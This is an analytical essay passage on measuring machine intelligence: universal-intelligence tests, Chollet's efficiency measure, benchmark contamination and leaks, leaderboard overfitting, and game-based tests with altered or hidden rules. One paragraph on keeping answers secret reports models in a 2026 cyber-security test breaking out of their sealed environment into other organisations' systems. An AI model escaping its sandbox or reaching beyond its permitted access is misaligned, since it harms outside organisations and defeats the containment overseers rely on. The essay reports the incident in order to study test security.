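In *Measuring universal intelligence*, Hernández-Orallo and Dowe (2010) tried to turn the formula into a test that people could run. Drawing environments at random with Legg and Hutter's weights would not work, because the simplest ones would keep coming up. They estimated that the 16 or so environments with a complexity of 4 or less have about 95 per cent of the weight. A developer who knew the reference machine could prepare for the test by storing a good strategy for each of the 16, which would make something like Block's lookup table practical.

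They begin by discarding environments that can't separate good agents from bad ones. The agent's actions must always be able to affect its rewards within a set number of steps, so there are no dead ends where nothing matters. Rewards run from −1 to 1, and an agent that acts at random must average zero. In place of K they use a measure that a computer can calculate, which adds the length of the environment's program to the logarithm of its longest response time. An earlier test of Hernández-Orallo's graded letter series in a similar way: a, d, g, j has a complexity of 9, while c, a, b, d, b, c, c, e, c, d has a complexity of 14. (The next letters are m and d.)

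The test itself is a loop:

1. Start with a complexity level ξ of 1 and a time limit τ of one microsecond.
2. Choose an unused environment with a complexity between ξ − 1 and ξ. If none is left, raise ξ by 1 and look again.
3. Let the agent act until the time runs out, and record its average reward r.
4. Change ξ to ξ + ξr/2, make τ half as long again, and return to step 2.

The tester can stop at any time, and the score is the average of all recorded rewards. If an agent at level 8 earns an average reward of 0.5, the level rises to 10. If the agent then averages −0.5, the level falls to 7.5. An agent might try to stay among easy environments by doing well in one and failing very slightly in the next, but a small failure lowers the level only slightly, and a large one lowers the score.

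The time limit starts so low because the tester may have no idea how fast the agent is. A low starting limit penalizes slow agents. Fifty rounds take about 21 minutes, and the last round takes seven of those. An agent that needs four seconds per action can act in only the last 12 environments, and the other 38 count as zeros in the average. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe allow testers to start from a longer limit if they know something about the agent, and they also describe a version that counts actions instead of seconds.

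The score doesn't include the level the agent reached. A strong agent soon moves on to environments where it earns lower rewards, so it makes sense to look at both the score and the level. Even a high level doesn't guarantee that the environments were hard. An environment's complex parts could appear only after one particular sequence of 20 left-or-right choices. An agent choosing at random would find that sequence about once in a million attempts and would otherwise see only the simple parts.

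### Twenty people against a simple program

The following year, members of the same group tested a simplified version on people and a program. In *Comparing humans and AI agents*, Insa-Cabrera, Dowe and colleagues (2011) compared 20 staff and doctoral students from a university department with Q-learning. Q-learning is a standard program that keeps a table of the reward it expects from each action in each situation and corrects the table as it goes. The test did not adapt to the agent and had seven exercises of fixed length, each set in a space of three to nine linked cells. Two objects, Good and Evil, moved around the cells in repeating patterns, leaving positive and negative rewards respectively. The players could see everything but didn't know at first which object was which. They had between 20 and 80 moves to work out the pattern and stay close to Good.

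The people averaged 0.237 and Q-learning averaged 0.259, and the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.506). Twenty people are too few to show that the two perform equally well, but the published statistics are consistent with a human lead of no more than about 0.05 on a scale from −1 to 1. Both did worse when the patterns were more complex, with correlations of −0.26 for the people and −0.44 for the program. Although the scores reflected the difficulty of the exercises, they did not distinguish people from a program that Insa-Cabrera and colleagues did not consider very intelligent. The researchers concluded that the test was probably not general enough.

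The researchers had helped the program by choosing its two settings after trying 400 combinations on random environments, which is a mild form of look-alike training. The exercises were also unrelated, so people could not build on what they had learnt. *The ANYNT Project Intelligence Test Λone*, a later paper by Insa-Cabrera, Hernández-Orallo and colleagues, adds that Good and Evil never reacted to the player, which kept the number of situations small enough for the program's table to handle.

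The 2011 paper attributes the result mainly to the choice of environments. Weighting by simplicity produces many very simple patterns and almost no rich interaction, where people might be expected to do better. Another possible explanation is that people are not especially good in arbitrary environments. Legg and Hutter had already wondered whether a human would score much higher than some learning algorithms, since so much of the brain is specialised for processing sensory information. The trial can't settle which explanation is right. Under either one, a tester would learn very little from this test about whether a system could run an office.

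### Efficiency at learning

François Chollet, a machine-learning researcher then at Google, thought that measuring skill was a mistake in the first place. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), he argued that developers can buy skill at almost any task, either by building in their own knowledge of it or by supplying huge amounts of practice. He instead defined intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires skill over a range of tasks, given its prior knowledge, its experience and how far the tasks require it to generalise. Leaving out several details, the credit for each task is:

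generalisation difficulty / (prior knowledge + experience)

Prior knowledge is the relevant information the system had at the start, and experience is the relevant information it got from practice. Generalisation difficulty is how far the test goes beyond what the system practised. Suppose two programs start knowing nothing about a card game and end up playing it equally well, one after 20 hands and the other after two million. They would score the same on a test of skill, but Chollet would rate the first far higher.

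He also wanted tests to measure *developer-aware generalisation*, which is the ability to handle situations that neither the system nor its developer has met before. The usual split between training and test data ensures only that the items are new to the system. A chess program may perfectly play an endgame it has never seen, but if it does so because a programmer wrote a rule for that endgame, the programmer did the generalising.

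Chollet wanted a test to state the range of problems it covers, rather than include every computable environment. He argued that human intelligence is itself general only over the sort of problems people face. As evidence, he noted that people are quite good at finding a short route through a set of cities on a map but very bad at finding the longest one, although the two problems are almost identical mathematically. He also wanted a test to rely only on knowledge that nearly everyone has, such as counting, simple geometry and the idea that objects persist. The ARC puzzles were his attempt at such a test.

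Prior knowledge and experience are very hard to measure. Nobody can calculate Chollet's full formula exactly because, like Υ, it uses the lengths of shortest programs. Nobody can say how much of a language model's training is relevant to a particular puzzle, either. In practice, a tester can only choose new tasks that need little knowledge and hope that no system has a large head start.

### One pair of systems, four rankings

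Armstrong's standard, that a machine should not be extremely stupid where humans have minimal competence, also bases its range of environments on what humans can do. But it sets a minimum for each task instead of averaging across them, so excellent results on nine tasks can't make up for a disastrous result on a tenth. A tester who is trying to make the system fail is more likely to find a task like the tenth.

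Imagine two systems. System A is a household and office assistant. Its developers trained it on millions of examples of nearly everything ordinary people do, and it responds in a hundredth of a second. When something is really new, it copes clumsily and learns slowly. System B started with almost no knowledge. It can find the pattern in nearly any abstract puzzle after a few tries, but it takes a minute over every action, and it can't hold a conversation, read a map or plan a meal.

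| Approach | Ranks higher | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Legg and Hutter | B | Simple environments have most of the weight. B learns their patterns sooner, and thinking time doesn't count. |
| Hernández-Orallo and Dowe, timed version | A | In 21 minutes A can act in 27 environments. B can act in only five, and takes 17 actions in total. |
| Chollet | B | B gains more skill from less knowledge and practice. |
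| Armstrong | A | B fails badly at things that most people can manage. |

Small changes to the story would alter the table. If the tester counted actions instead of seconds, Hernández-Orallo and Dowe's test would favour B as well. If B did well in simple environments only because its developers had stored a strategy for each of them, Legg and Hutter would still rank it just as high, since they say they do not care whether an agent succeeds by a clever algorithm or an absurdly large lookup table. Chollet, however, would count the stored strategies as prior knowledge and might well put A first.

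The right ranking depends partly on what the tester wants the system for. A is the better choice for someone who needs a household run next week, but if someone is willing to teach B to read a map, B could be better for work that nobody has thought of yet.

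## Keeping the test secret and fresh

A test stays unanticipated only until its items reach the developers or their training text. A tester can withhold the items, write them after a system's training has ended, mark the files so that developers can filter them out, or have a program generate new items for every run.

Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato (2026), in *Benchmark Contamination*, list five ways an answer can reach a system. Its training data may contain the item itself, the document behind the item, a later report of how the matter turned out, or many other items built to the same pattern. The system may also find the answer during the test. They argue that withholding the items blocks only the first of these routes.

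### Private sets

A *private set* is a group of test items that the tester withholds from the public. It prevents the most common accident, in which someone posts a test online, a web crawler copies the page, and the answers end up in the next model's training data. But the tester then has to run every test or find someone trustworthy to do it.

Many of the strongest models run only on their developers' computers, so testing one means sending the questions to its developer. A set is *semi-private* if the tester runs outside companies' models on it, and the ARC-AGI tests have both semi-private and fully private sets. Epoch AI, a research institute, publishes only a few problems from FrontierMath, its collection of very hard mathematics problems. According to its *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4*, staff had trouble running OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro through Epoch's testing software, so they ran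 the 48 hardest problems on the ChatGPT website instead. This sent OpenAI's servers 20 problems that Epoch had been withholding from the company, though OpenAI may never have looked at them.

A private item may also have a public source. Angulo and colleagues give the example of a private genetics test written from published case reports. A model trained on those reports can recall each case without having seen the question. Sometimes even the item's author doesn't know the source exists. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* describes a problem that no model had solved until GPT-5.4 Pro did, apparently by finding a 2011 preprint, unknown to the problem's author, that let it skip much of the intended work.

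The answers also have to stay secret during the test. In a coding test, the project's saved history may contain the fix the system is supposed to work out, and a system with web access may find the whole test online. Testers can remove answers from the files, cut off web access and read the logs. Even isolation failed in July 2026, when models taking a cyber-security test broke out of their sealed environment and into other organisations' systems. The operator and independent investigators disagree about whether the models reached an answer key. Angulo and colleagues treat the incident as proof that isolation can fail, but not as evidence of how often it does.

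### Items newer than the system

A model that finished training in March can't have memorised a question that someone wrote in June. LiveBench, a collection of tasks for language models, relies on this, so its maintainers have to keep replacing old questions with new ones for as long as the test is in use. September's questions may be harder than June's, so the tester has to run older models again on the new batch before comparing them with newer ones.

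A newly written question can still have an answer that was in the model's training data. In an example from Angulo and colleagues, a model must predict which gene causes a disease, using only evidence from before the discovery. If the model's training data run past the discovery, it may reproduce the gene from those data instead of inferring it from the evidence. Testers usually have to trust the developer's statement of when training ended.

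In September 2026, Epoch AI set a test of questions that nobody had answered. Its *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) describes 68 Erdős problems, named after the mathematician Paul Erdős, that were still open in August. A system has to prove or disprove each one in Lean, a language in which a computer can check proofs. A model whose training ended by August can't have memorised the solutions, though later models may train on any that people publish.

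### Marker strings

A marker string, often called a canary, is a sequence of characters that the tester puts in every test file and that should occur nowhere else. Developers can delete any document that contains it before training. This takes almost no effort and helps careful developers avoid training on the test by accident, but a developer who wants the test items can ignore the string. *Recent Advances in Large Language Model Benchmarks against Data Contamination* (2025) points out that the method works only if developers look for the string and act on it.

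The string also disappears when someone copies a question into a forum post or rewrites it. *Silicon Bureaucracy and AI Test-Oriented Education* warns that paraphrases, discussions and partial solutions can stay in the training data after a developer has removed the original items. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) tried several filters, including some that model developers have described, on training items that were equivalent to known programming problems but worded differently. No single filter removed more than 6.5 per cent of these items.

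A marker can also help a tester discover a leak. *AgentFairBench* (2026), which tests whether AI agents discriminate, has the same 28-character string in its public repository and on every private item. If a model reproduces the string, it may have trained on the public files. If its developers never had access to those files, the private items have probably leaked, but it would be hard to establish this lack of access because the repository is public. With a different string for each set, the tester could see more directly which one had leaked.

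### Items that a program writes

If a program writes new items for each run, there is no fixed list to leak. Angulo and colleagues recommend publishing the program so that outsiders can inspect it and generate their own items. But the program usually has to work out the right answers too, which is much easier for logic puzzles and sums than for a request to plan a funeral.

Questions written by a program also share everything the programmer left fixed. Suppose a program writes questions of the form "Anna buys 12 pens at 35 pence each. How much does she pay?" With 50 names, 90 quantities and 90 prices, it can produce 405,000 questions, but a system can answer any of them with one multiplication. Real generators are more varied, but ZebraLogic, a set of 1,000 program-written logic puzzles, has the same weakness. The clues change, but the solver always eliminates possibilities until one arrangement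 is left.

Angulo and colleagues count a published generator as a defence against systems that have only learnt a pattern. That seems too hopeful, because a developer can run the generator a million times and train on the results. They also suggest making changes that shouldn't matter, such as new names or an irrelevant clause, and reporting how much the score moves. A large drop is evidence that the system relied on the wording. But a system that has learnt to multiply the number of pens by the price in pence will pass this check easily, and may still be unable to do anything else.

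### Why secret items don't stop look-alike training

Developers can prepare for a test without seeing its items if they know what type of items it has. Spiesberger and colleagues measured how much this can help. They took 250 items from MuSR, a set of long reasoning puzzles, and trained the language model Olmo 3 on copies or rewritten versions of half of them, with worked answers. They then tested it on the originals of both halves.

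Olmo 3's accuracy rose by about 20 percentage points on both the half of the MuSR puzzles it had trained on and the half it had not. Its accuracy on another set of detective puzzles stayed flat, which suggests that it had learnt something specific to MuSR. That comparison is weak, though, because Olmo 3 scored 28 per cent on the other set, close to the 24 per cent or so expected from guessing. Training on texts about similar subjects that were not versions of the puzzles made almost no difference.

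A small share of rewritten puzzles in the training data is enough to produce the gain. Spiesberger and colleagues estimated that about 4 in 10,000 items in real training data are rewordings of some test item. When they mixed in rewritten MuSR puzzles at that rate, accuracy on the unseen puzzles still rose by 10 or 11 points. The size of the gain varies. On MBPP, a set of short programming tasks, training on rewritten versions of half the tasks added 7 points on the other half.

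The unseen half of MuSR was effectively a private set in this experiment, and a developer could have truthfully said that the model had never trained on it. To prevent training on similar items, a tester has to conceal the type of task as well as the items themselves. That is possible only until someone describes the test, which usually happens when the first result is published.

### How a secret set wears out

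Even if nobody reads the private items, each score that the tester reports reveals a little about the answers. Suppose a hidden test has 100 yes-or-no questions. Someone who can't see them fills in 101 answer sheets by tossing a coin, and submits them all. On average, a sheet's score is about four away from 50. The submitter reverses every answer on the sheets that scored below 50, so the sheets are now right about 54 per cent of the time. Taking a majority vote of the sheets on each question then produces a new sheet that should get about 79 questions right, even though the submitter still knows nothing about the subject.

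Ordinary selection causes a milder version of this. If a system's true accuracy is 50 per cent, its score on 100 items has a standard error, or typical chance error, of √(0.5 × 0.5 / 100) = 0.05, which is 5 points. Suppose a developer tests 27 equally good variants and their errors are independent. The highest of 27 such scores is expected to be about two standard errors above the true value, so the best variant will look about 10 points better than it is. The excess depends on the number of variants and the number of items:

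| Equally good variants tested | Expected excess of the best score, 100 items | Expected excess of the best score, 1,000 items |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 2.8 points | 0.9 points |
| 5 | 5.8 points | 1.8 points |
| 10 | 7.7 points | 2.4 points |
| 27 | 10 points | 3.2 points |
| 100 | 12.5 points | 4.0 points |

The excess is smaller if the variants make similar errors. For 27 variants tested on 100 items, a correlation of 0.75 between their errors reduces it from 10 points to 5.

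Statisticians call this the winner's curse. The tester can remove it by running the chosen variant once on fresh items. If there are none, the tester can use some of the existing items to choose the variant and the rest to score it. *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (2026) proposes repeating this with different splits.

Another remedy is to report fewer scores. In the Ladder, a scheme Blum and Hardt proposed in 2015, a leaderboard announces a new score only when it beats the previous best by a clear margin. The coin-tosser would then learn nothing from nearly all of the 101 sheets. *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* (Allouah and Duchi, 2026) explains that the number of test items needed under the Ladder grows with the logarithm of the number of submissions. If the tester has to give an accurate score for every submission, the number of items needed can grow with the square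 root instead. Going from 100 submissions to 10,000 doubles the logarithm but multiplies the square root by ten.

Allouah and Duchi found that this protection weakens when a leaderboard reports many scores for each system, such as one for each type of task. A system can then set a record in many ways, and each record reveals something about the test. They showed this with stored results from several real benchmarks, using programs that sent each question to one of two language models at random. After up to 32,768 submissions, they combined the programs by majority vote, much as the coin-tosser did. On a benchmark called HELM Lite, the combined program took an undeserved first place in 0.8 per cent of trials when the leaderboard revealed only new overall records. It did so in 99.2 per cent of trials when the leaderboard also revealed the task-by-task scores of every program that no earlier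 one had matched or beaten on all tasks.

Few developers would submit 32,768 entries, and Allouah and Duchi leave open how often ordinary work causes such trouble. They cite an analysis of more than 100 contests on Kaggle, a site for machine-learning competitions, which found little evidence of severe damage from reuse. *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (2026) also notes that the damage is often smaller than worst-case theory predicts. But it studies AI agents that revise themselves and test each new version on the same items, and such an agent could make submissions much faster than a human team. The paper suggests telling the agent only whether a new version has replaced the old one, and accounting for the information that even those decisions reveal.

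### Private testing on Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena's users write new questions every day, so it has no fixed set of questions that could become known. Developers can still test several variants of a model and choose the one with the highest rating, which may be high partly by luck because it depends on a limited number of votes. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) reports finding 27 unreleased models from Meta on the site between January and March 2025, shortly before Meta released Llama 4, and 10 from Google. Companies didn't have to publish the ratings of variants they didn't release. Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, which has its own models in the ranking.

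To see what a company could gain, the researchers entered the same model twice under different names. One copy was rated 1069 and the other 1052, with four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model were rated 1097 and 1059, with nine models between them. The researchers also simulated the gain from testing many variants, but the paper's figures are inconsistent. It reports a gain of about 100 points from 10 variants in one place and about 50 points from 20 in another.

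Private testing also supplies material for look-alike training, because a company sees the questions its model answers. Singh and colleagues estimated that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of the Arena's data. When they raised the share of Arena data in a model's training from none to 70 per cent, its win rate on ArenaHard, a related test, rose from 23.5 to 49.9 per cent.

LMArena's operators disputed much of this in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*. They said that their testing policy had been public since March 2024 and that any company could enter as many variants as capacity allowed. They pointed out that ArenaHard is a fixed set of 500 questions with a language model as the judge, so a gain on it isn't a gain on the Arena. They objected that the simulation used an arbitrary spread of scores, and that the two copies' ratings were within each other's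 margins of error. They estimated the gain at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, shrinking towards zero as new votes came in.

The operators are right that new votes reduce the effect of luck on a score. If a variant's score is 20 points too high after 2,000 votes, the excess falls to about 10 points after another 2,000 and to about 2 after 20,000 in total. A fixed private test set has no such correction. The operators' point about margins of error is less convincing, because picking the best of many scores exploits those margins.

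Singh and colleagues wanted the Arena to publish every rating, including those of private variants, and to limit each company to perhaps three variants at a time. LMArena promised a smaller change. If a company had tested more than ten variants at once, the released model's score would be provisional until the model received 2,000 new votes. Simon Willison, a software developer, thought the operators' first reply missed the most interesting problem, which was that companies could quietly drop their bad results.

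### Trusting whoever holds the questions

Secrecy makes mistakes harder to find. Epoch AI at first estimated that 7 per cent of FrontierMath's problems had errors. In October 2025, according to its *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today’s models* (2025), it knew of uncorrected errors in 2 per cent and assumed 10 per cent to be cautious. An AI-assisted audit then led to a new version in June 2026 that addressed errors in 42 per cent. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* lists 135 problems corrected and 12 removed. The models' ranking hardly changed, but Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that every model's score went up. The published scores had therefore understated the models' mathematical ability for more than a year. Outsiders might have noticed the errors sooner if they could have seen more than a handful of the problems.

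People outside Epoch AI also had to trust it about who else could see the FrontierMath problems. When Epoch announced the benchmark in November 2024, it did not say that OpenAI had paid for it. Epoch's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* later explained that OpenAI had commissioned and owned 300 problems, and had the questions and solutions for all but 50. Those 50 were still being prepared, and OpenAI would get only the questions. Epoch had needed OpenAI's permission to reveal OpenAI's role, and got it only shortly before OpenAI announced its o3 model, along with a FrontierMath score, that December. Many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems hadn't known that OpenAI was involved.

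In its defence, Epoch said that OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on the problems. An OpenAI researcher said the company had not used them at all to guide o3's development. Epoch was free to test any company's models and publish the results, and it has argued that developers benefit from having a test they haven't spoiled.

Critics replied that a company can gain from a test without training on it, by using it to choose between versions of a model. In *A Harsh Lesson About the World of Tech*, the economist Paul Romer complained that the planned set of 50 problems would not show how OpenAI's model did on problems that nobody at the company had seen. A company with the questions could pay mathematicians to solve them. OpenAI had also run its own tests of o3. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* says that Epoch took no part in those tests, and that its own results may have differed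 because OpenAI used a different selection of problems, better software around the model or more computing power.

Epoch apologised to its contributors and promised to disclose such arrangements from the start. It also changed which problems it shared with OpenAI. By the time Epoch tested GPT-5.4, OpenAI had the questions for all 290 private problems in the three easier tiers and the solutions to 237 of them. But in the hardest tier, Epoch withheld both the questions and the solutions for 20 of the 48 problems. This met Romer's objection for those 20, except that Epoch could have exposed them to OpenAI by running the company's models on them.

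Comparing scores on the withheld problems with scores on the rest has shown no clear sign of misuse. In the easier tiers, GPT-5.4 Pro solved 52 per cent of the problems whose solutions OpenAI had and 42 per cent of the others. In the hardest tier, it solved 25 per cent of those whose solutions OpenAI had and 55 per cent of the others. Epoch found neither difference statistically significant. But with only 53 withheld solutions in the easier tiers, a gap would have to reach about 15 points to be distinguishable from chance, so this comparison could easily miss a modest advantage.

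Epoch AI has since tried a test that depends much less on trust. Its *FrontierMath* page on open problems describes a public set of questions that professional mathematicians have tried and failed to answer, with a program to check any proposed solution. Schmidt Sciences, a foundation, paid for the work. Epoch charges for use of the checking programs but promises to sell access on equal terms, with no exclusive deals. The approach suits only problems whose answers a program can check, and some problems in the set may have no solution. Epoch also removes each problem once somebody solves it, so the set can show that a system has done something new but can't provide a score for comparing two systems.

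## Changing the rules

A judge in a Turing test can already ask anything, so it isn't obvious what changing the rules would add. Readers of *The flawed Turing test* pressed Armstrong on this. One argued that Turing's test has no syllabus to teach to and no fixed pass mark, since the machine only has to do as well as a person answering the same judge. Another pointed out that a hard enough question will baffle the person too, and thought the judge should look at whether the machine reacts to being baffled in a near-human way.

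Armstrong replied that he wanted to go outside the agreed format, which the judge isn't free to do. He suggested longer deadlines, speech, side bets, and tests lasting six months or more. He also suggested cutting a system off from the internet for a while, then testing it on concepts that arose in the meantime.

Such changes are useful because a learned routine and an understanding of the task produce the same behaviour as long as the task stays the same. A pianist who has learnt a song as a series of finger movements may sound just like one who understands the harmony, until the singer asks them to play it a tone lower.

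### Altered rules that the tester states

The mildest change is to alter one rule of a familiar task and tell the system about it. In ordinary arithmetic, 14 + 57 = 71. In base 8, which has no digits 8 or 9, 14 means twelve and 57 means forty-seven, so the correct answer is 73. *On the Eligibility of LLMs for Counterfactual Reasoning* (2025) breaks such sums into steps: convert to base 10, add, and convert back. These steps help explain some wrong answers. A system that answers 71 has probably ignored the change, whereas one that answers 59 has converted and added correctly but not converted back.

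*Reasoning or Reciting?* (2023) tested whether language models could tell which openings were legal in a version of chess with the knights and bishops swapped at the start. In ordinary chess, White can move the king's pawn forward and then move the bishop beside the king diagonally into the gap. After the swap, the piece beside the king is a knight, so that diagonal move is illegal. The language models of 2023 generally did worse on altered tasks like this than on the usual versions.

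Newer models cope well when only the appearance of a game changes. *Towards Improving Sequential Decision-Making in LLM Agents via Experience Memory* (2026) disguised tic-tac-toe in several ways. In one, players claim numbers from 1 to 9, and three numbers that add up to 15 win. This is the same game because the numbers fit into a three-by-three square whose rows, columns and diagonals all add up to 15. The disguises mostly made little difference to how well the models played, and the models often recognised the game. A model that recognises the game may use memorised strategies, so a disguise is a weaker test than a new rule, which can make those strategies wrong.

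Models still have trouble when a changed premise has many consequences. *The Illusion of What If* (2026) tested this with open-ended questions about altered worlds. The best model, GPT-5.5, scored 64.62, well short of full marks. It left gaps in the chain of causes (a rate of 49.3 per cent) more often than it drifted away from the premise (14.5 per cent).

### One position in reverse tic-tac-toe

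Decades ago, Martin Gardner, who wrote about mathematical games for Scientific American, described a reverse version of tic-tac-toe in which the first player to make three in a row loses. Suppose a tester explains this rule to a system and gives it the position below. The system plays X and moves next. The numbers mark empty squares.

| X | X | 3 |
|---|---|---|
| O | O | 6 |
| 7 | 8 | 9 |

Taking square 3 wins at once for X in the ordinary game but loses at once in the reverse game. Taking square 6 would normally help X by blocking O's line, but in the reverse game it helps O by removing a square where O would lose. O can then take 7. If X takes 8 or 9, O takes the other, and X has to take square 3 and lose. Squares 7, 8 and 9 each lead to a draw if both sides play well.

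| What the system does | What it would show |
|---|---|
| Takes 3, and when asked, says that three in a row wins | It missed or misunderstood the new rule. |
| Takes 3, but states the new rule correctly | It knows the rule but has fallen back on its old routine. |
| Takes 6 | It may have applied the rule to its own lines but not to its opponent's, or not looked far enough ahead. |
| Takes 7, 8 or 9 | It may have adapted, or it may have been lucky. |
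| Misses the win at 3 under the ordinary rules as well | It plays badly anyway, so its move in the reverse game reveals little about adapting. |

A system that chose at random would pick a good square three times in five, so the tester needs more than one position. Such a system would get ten similar positions right only about once in 165 attempts. Even ten good moves might come from memory, because people have long written about the reverse game. A more obscure change, such as making rows and columns win but diagonals lose, would reduce that risk.

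### Rules that arrive with the game

A tester can also use a whole game the system has never seen, and reveal its rules only when play begins. According to the textbook *Learning to Play* (2026), Pell introduced Meta-Game Playing in 1992, along with an early program that generated games automatically. His game-playing program, Metagamer, could play chess-like games from a description of their rules.

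Stanford University's General Game Playing project later developed competitions around the same idea. The organisers write the rules of each game in a formal language and reveal them at the start, before the programs play one another. AlphaZero, the DeepMind program that plays chess, Go and shogi at a superhuman level, could not enter such a contest without modification. It learns by playing against itself, so it needs the rules before training. Its developers also have to design its inputs and outputs by hand for each game, whereas general game-playing programs generate theirs from the written rules.

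The language used to describe games limits which ones a test can include. *Measuring Intelligence through Games* (Schaul, Togelius and Schmidhuber, 2011) explains that Stanford's Game Description Language specifies objects, legal moves and their effects, and suits board games best. In the version the paper discusses, players can see everything, so poker is excluded. The language also takes two pages to describe tic-tac-toe, while Ludi, a language designed for a narrower set of board games, needs six lines.

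A program that has the full rules can try out moves in its own copy of the game before making one. Schaul and colleagues therefore thought the competition tested reading and simulation more than learning from experience. Samothrakis, Soemers and Machlanski (2024), in *Games of Knightian Uncertainty as AGI testbeds*, go further, saying that the players "are not general in any sense". That seems too harsh, since working out how to play well from unfamiliar rules is a real skill, though a different one from finding out what the rules are.

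*Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models* (2026) calls the problem an enduring challenge, and has language models write programs that play the games instead of playing themselves. The models write a search program that works across games and derive hints about good moves from each game's rules. A win by such a program is evidence that the language model can write a player, which is a different ability from playing.

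Scientific American's *Truly Intelligent AI Could Play by the Rules, No Matter How Strange* proposes a "Gardner test", which would replace the formal language with ordinary English. A system would receive the rules when the game begins and have to play well without human help. Breaking even one rule would count as a failure.

This proposal would begin with Connect Four, Hex, Pentago and games from Gardner's columns. A language model has probably read about many of these, and revealing the rules late doesn't make a well-known game new. The proposal also demands perfect obedience to the rules, which most people couldn't manage, since beginners make illegal moves and then correct them. A tester could record illegal moves and poor strategy separately, and compare both with the results of people who are also new to the game.

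### Rules the player has to discover

Schaul and colleagues wanted players to find out how a game works by playing it. They adapted Legg and Hutter's universal intelligence by restricting the environments to games written in some description language. Much like Hernández-Orallo and Dowe, they measured a game's complexity by adding the length of its description to the logarithm of the computing time one round needs. The tester draws games at random, favouring simple ones, and averages the player's results. The tester can stop after any number of games, but more games give a more accurate estimate.

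For each game, the player gets a fixed amount of time, which it divides into a learning phase and an evaluation phase. It decides when to switch, and can't switch back. Scores in the learning phase don't count, so the player can experiment without lowering its result. The result is the average score per completed round in the evaluation phase. If the tester used the total instead, a player could gain by rushing through thousands of rounds at random. If the tester rewarded improvement, a player could do badly on purpose at first and then play normally.

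Schaul and colleagues considered the objection that most randomly drawn games would be meaningless. They answered that everyone fails an impossible game and nearly everyone masters a trivial one, so the ranking depends on the games in between. Impossible and trivial games still waste much of the testing time, and the researchers suggested screening games for playability first. They also suggested breaking an existing game such as *Super Mario Bros* into components, like how scoring works or what happens when Mario runs into an enemy, and generating variants. Developers could prepare for such a test by training on games from the same language, as they can with any published generator.

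Li, Qiu and colleagues (2026) wrote 20 text games for *Learn2Play Bench*, which tests how well recent models discover rules. The games' hidden rules are unfamiliar or contradict common sense. In one game, stealing a colleague's lunch leads to promotion and hard work does not. In another, the player chooses dishes for a king and has to infer his tastes from what he rejects. The player sees a goal and a list of possible actions, and plays 10 rounds of each of the five hardest games and 5 rounds of each of the others. A score of 100 is a reference value, which is the proven maximum in most games.

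They compared 11 models with 21 to 30 college students per game. Each model ran in a *harness*, software that controls the model's input, memory and tools. Most of the results below come from a harness called OpenCode. The first column of scores uses each player's best round, and the second averages all rounds.

| Player | Best round | All rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Top student in each game | 84.3 | 53.5 |
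| Claude Opus 5 with Claude Code | 81.8 | 62.3 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 with OpenCode | 80.1 | 61.0 |
| GPT-6 Astra with OpenCode | 76.2 | 56.1 |
| Claude Opus 5 with OpenCode | 74.5 | 53.8 |
| Average student | 43.6 | 31.2 |
| GPT-5 Mini with OpenCode | 34.0 | 22.3 |

Li and colleagues emphasise that the best people beat the best models. But the top row uses the highest score among about two dozen students in each game, while the models' figures are averages of three attempts. Picking the best of many scores inflates the result, as it does on a leaderboard. Opus 5.5 scored nearly twice as much as the average student, which is a fairer comparison for a typical run. The students were at a disadvantage, though, because only the models could use code, and in one game the models wrote programs to infer the hidden rules.

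The scores alone don't prove that the models learnt anything, since a clever guess can succeed in the first round. Li and colleagues therefore ran some models without any memory of earlier rounds. Opus 5's score then fell by 5.1 points from the early rounds to the late ones, whereas it rose by 21.3 with the OpenCode harness. The choice of harness also affected the results. GPT-5.6-SOL's best-round score was 57.0 with OpenCode and 74.3 with Codex, OpenAI's own harness, so testing it only with OpenCode would have underestimated the model.

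In half the games, the characters, objects or layout changed from round to round while the underlying rules stayed the same. This separates learning a rule from learning which option worked last time. In several rounds, one GPT-5 Mini run served the king the first dish on the menu at all three banquets, even though the menu had changed and he had rejected dishes in that position before. Opus 5 worked out which features he liked and found dishes with those features on new menus. In a separate comparison over ten rounds, Claude Sonnet 5 improved by 4.90 points per round when the situation stayed the same and by 2.23 when it changed. For Opus 5, the figures were 4.10 and 3.51.

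These results count against part of an argument that Togelius, who co-wrote the 2011 paper, made with colleagues in 2026. Popular Science's *Humans can still beat AI at video games* quotes their prediction of "almost certain failure" when a language model is given a game it hasn't seen. NYU's *Why AI Still Can’t Beat a New Video Game* summarises their reasons. Programs that learn by trial and error can fail after a change as small as a shift in colours. Planning programs need a fast, accurate simulation of the game, which most modern video games don't provide. Language models often need software that people have built for that game.

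Togelius and colleagues propose a much harder test than text games. A system would have to win the top 100 games on Steam, an online games shop, or in Apple's App Store, without training on any of them and in about the time a person needs. According to Popular Science, one curiosity-driven learning program may need about 37 hours of continuous play to finish a game, while people usually work out even completely new mechanics in under 10 hours. But bestselling games have guides, reviews and videos online, so it would be very hard to guarantee that a system had never seen them. Newly released games would be a better choice. A programmer who blogs as vjeux has offered $10,000 for an AI that beats, without prior knowledge, a less famous Steam game called *Gambonanza*, which he beat in about two hours on his first attempt.

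The prediction is clearly too strong for text games but may still be right about games that players watch and control in real time. Google DeepMind (2026) reports "human-like play" by its SIMA 2 agent in several three-dimensional games, including *No Man's Sky* and *Valheim*, using only the screen and ordinary keyboard and mouse controls. This is real progress on the controls, but DeepMind describes SIMA 2 as a companion that follows instructions, and following instructions in a well-known game is much easier than winning an unknown one alone. The ARC-AGI-3 games come without instructions, and they avoid some of these difficulties because they are new and visually simple.

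### Rules that change during play

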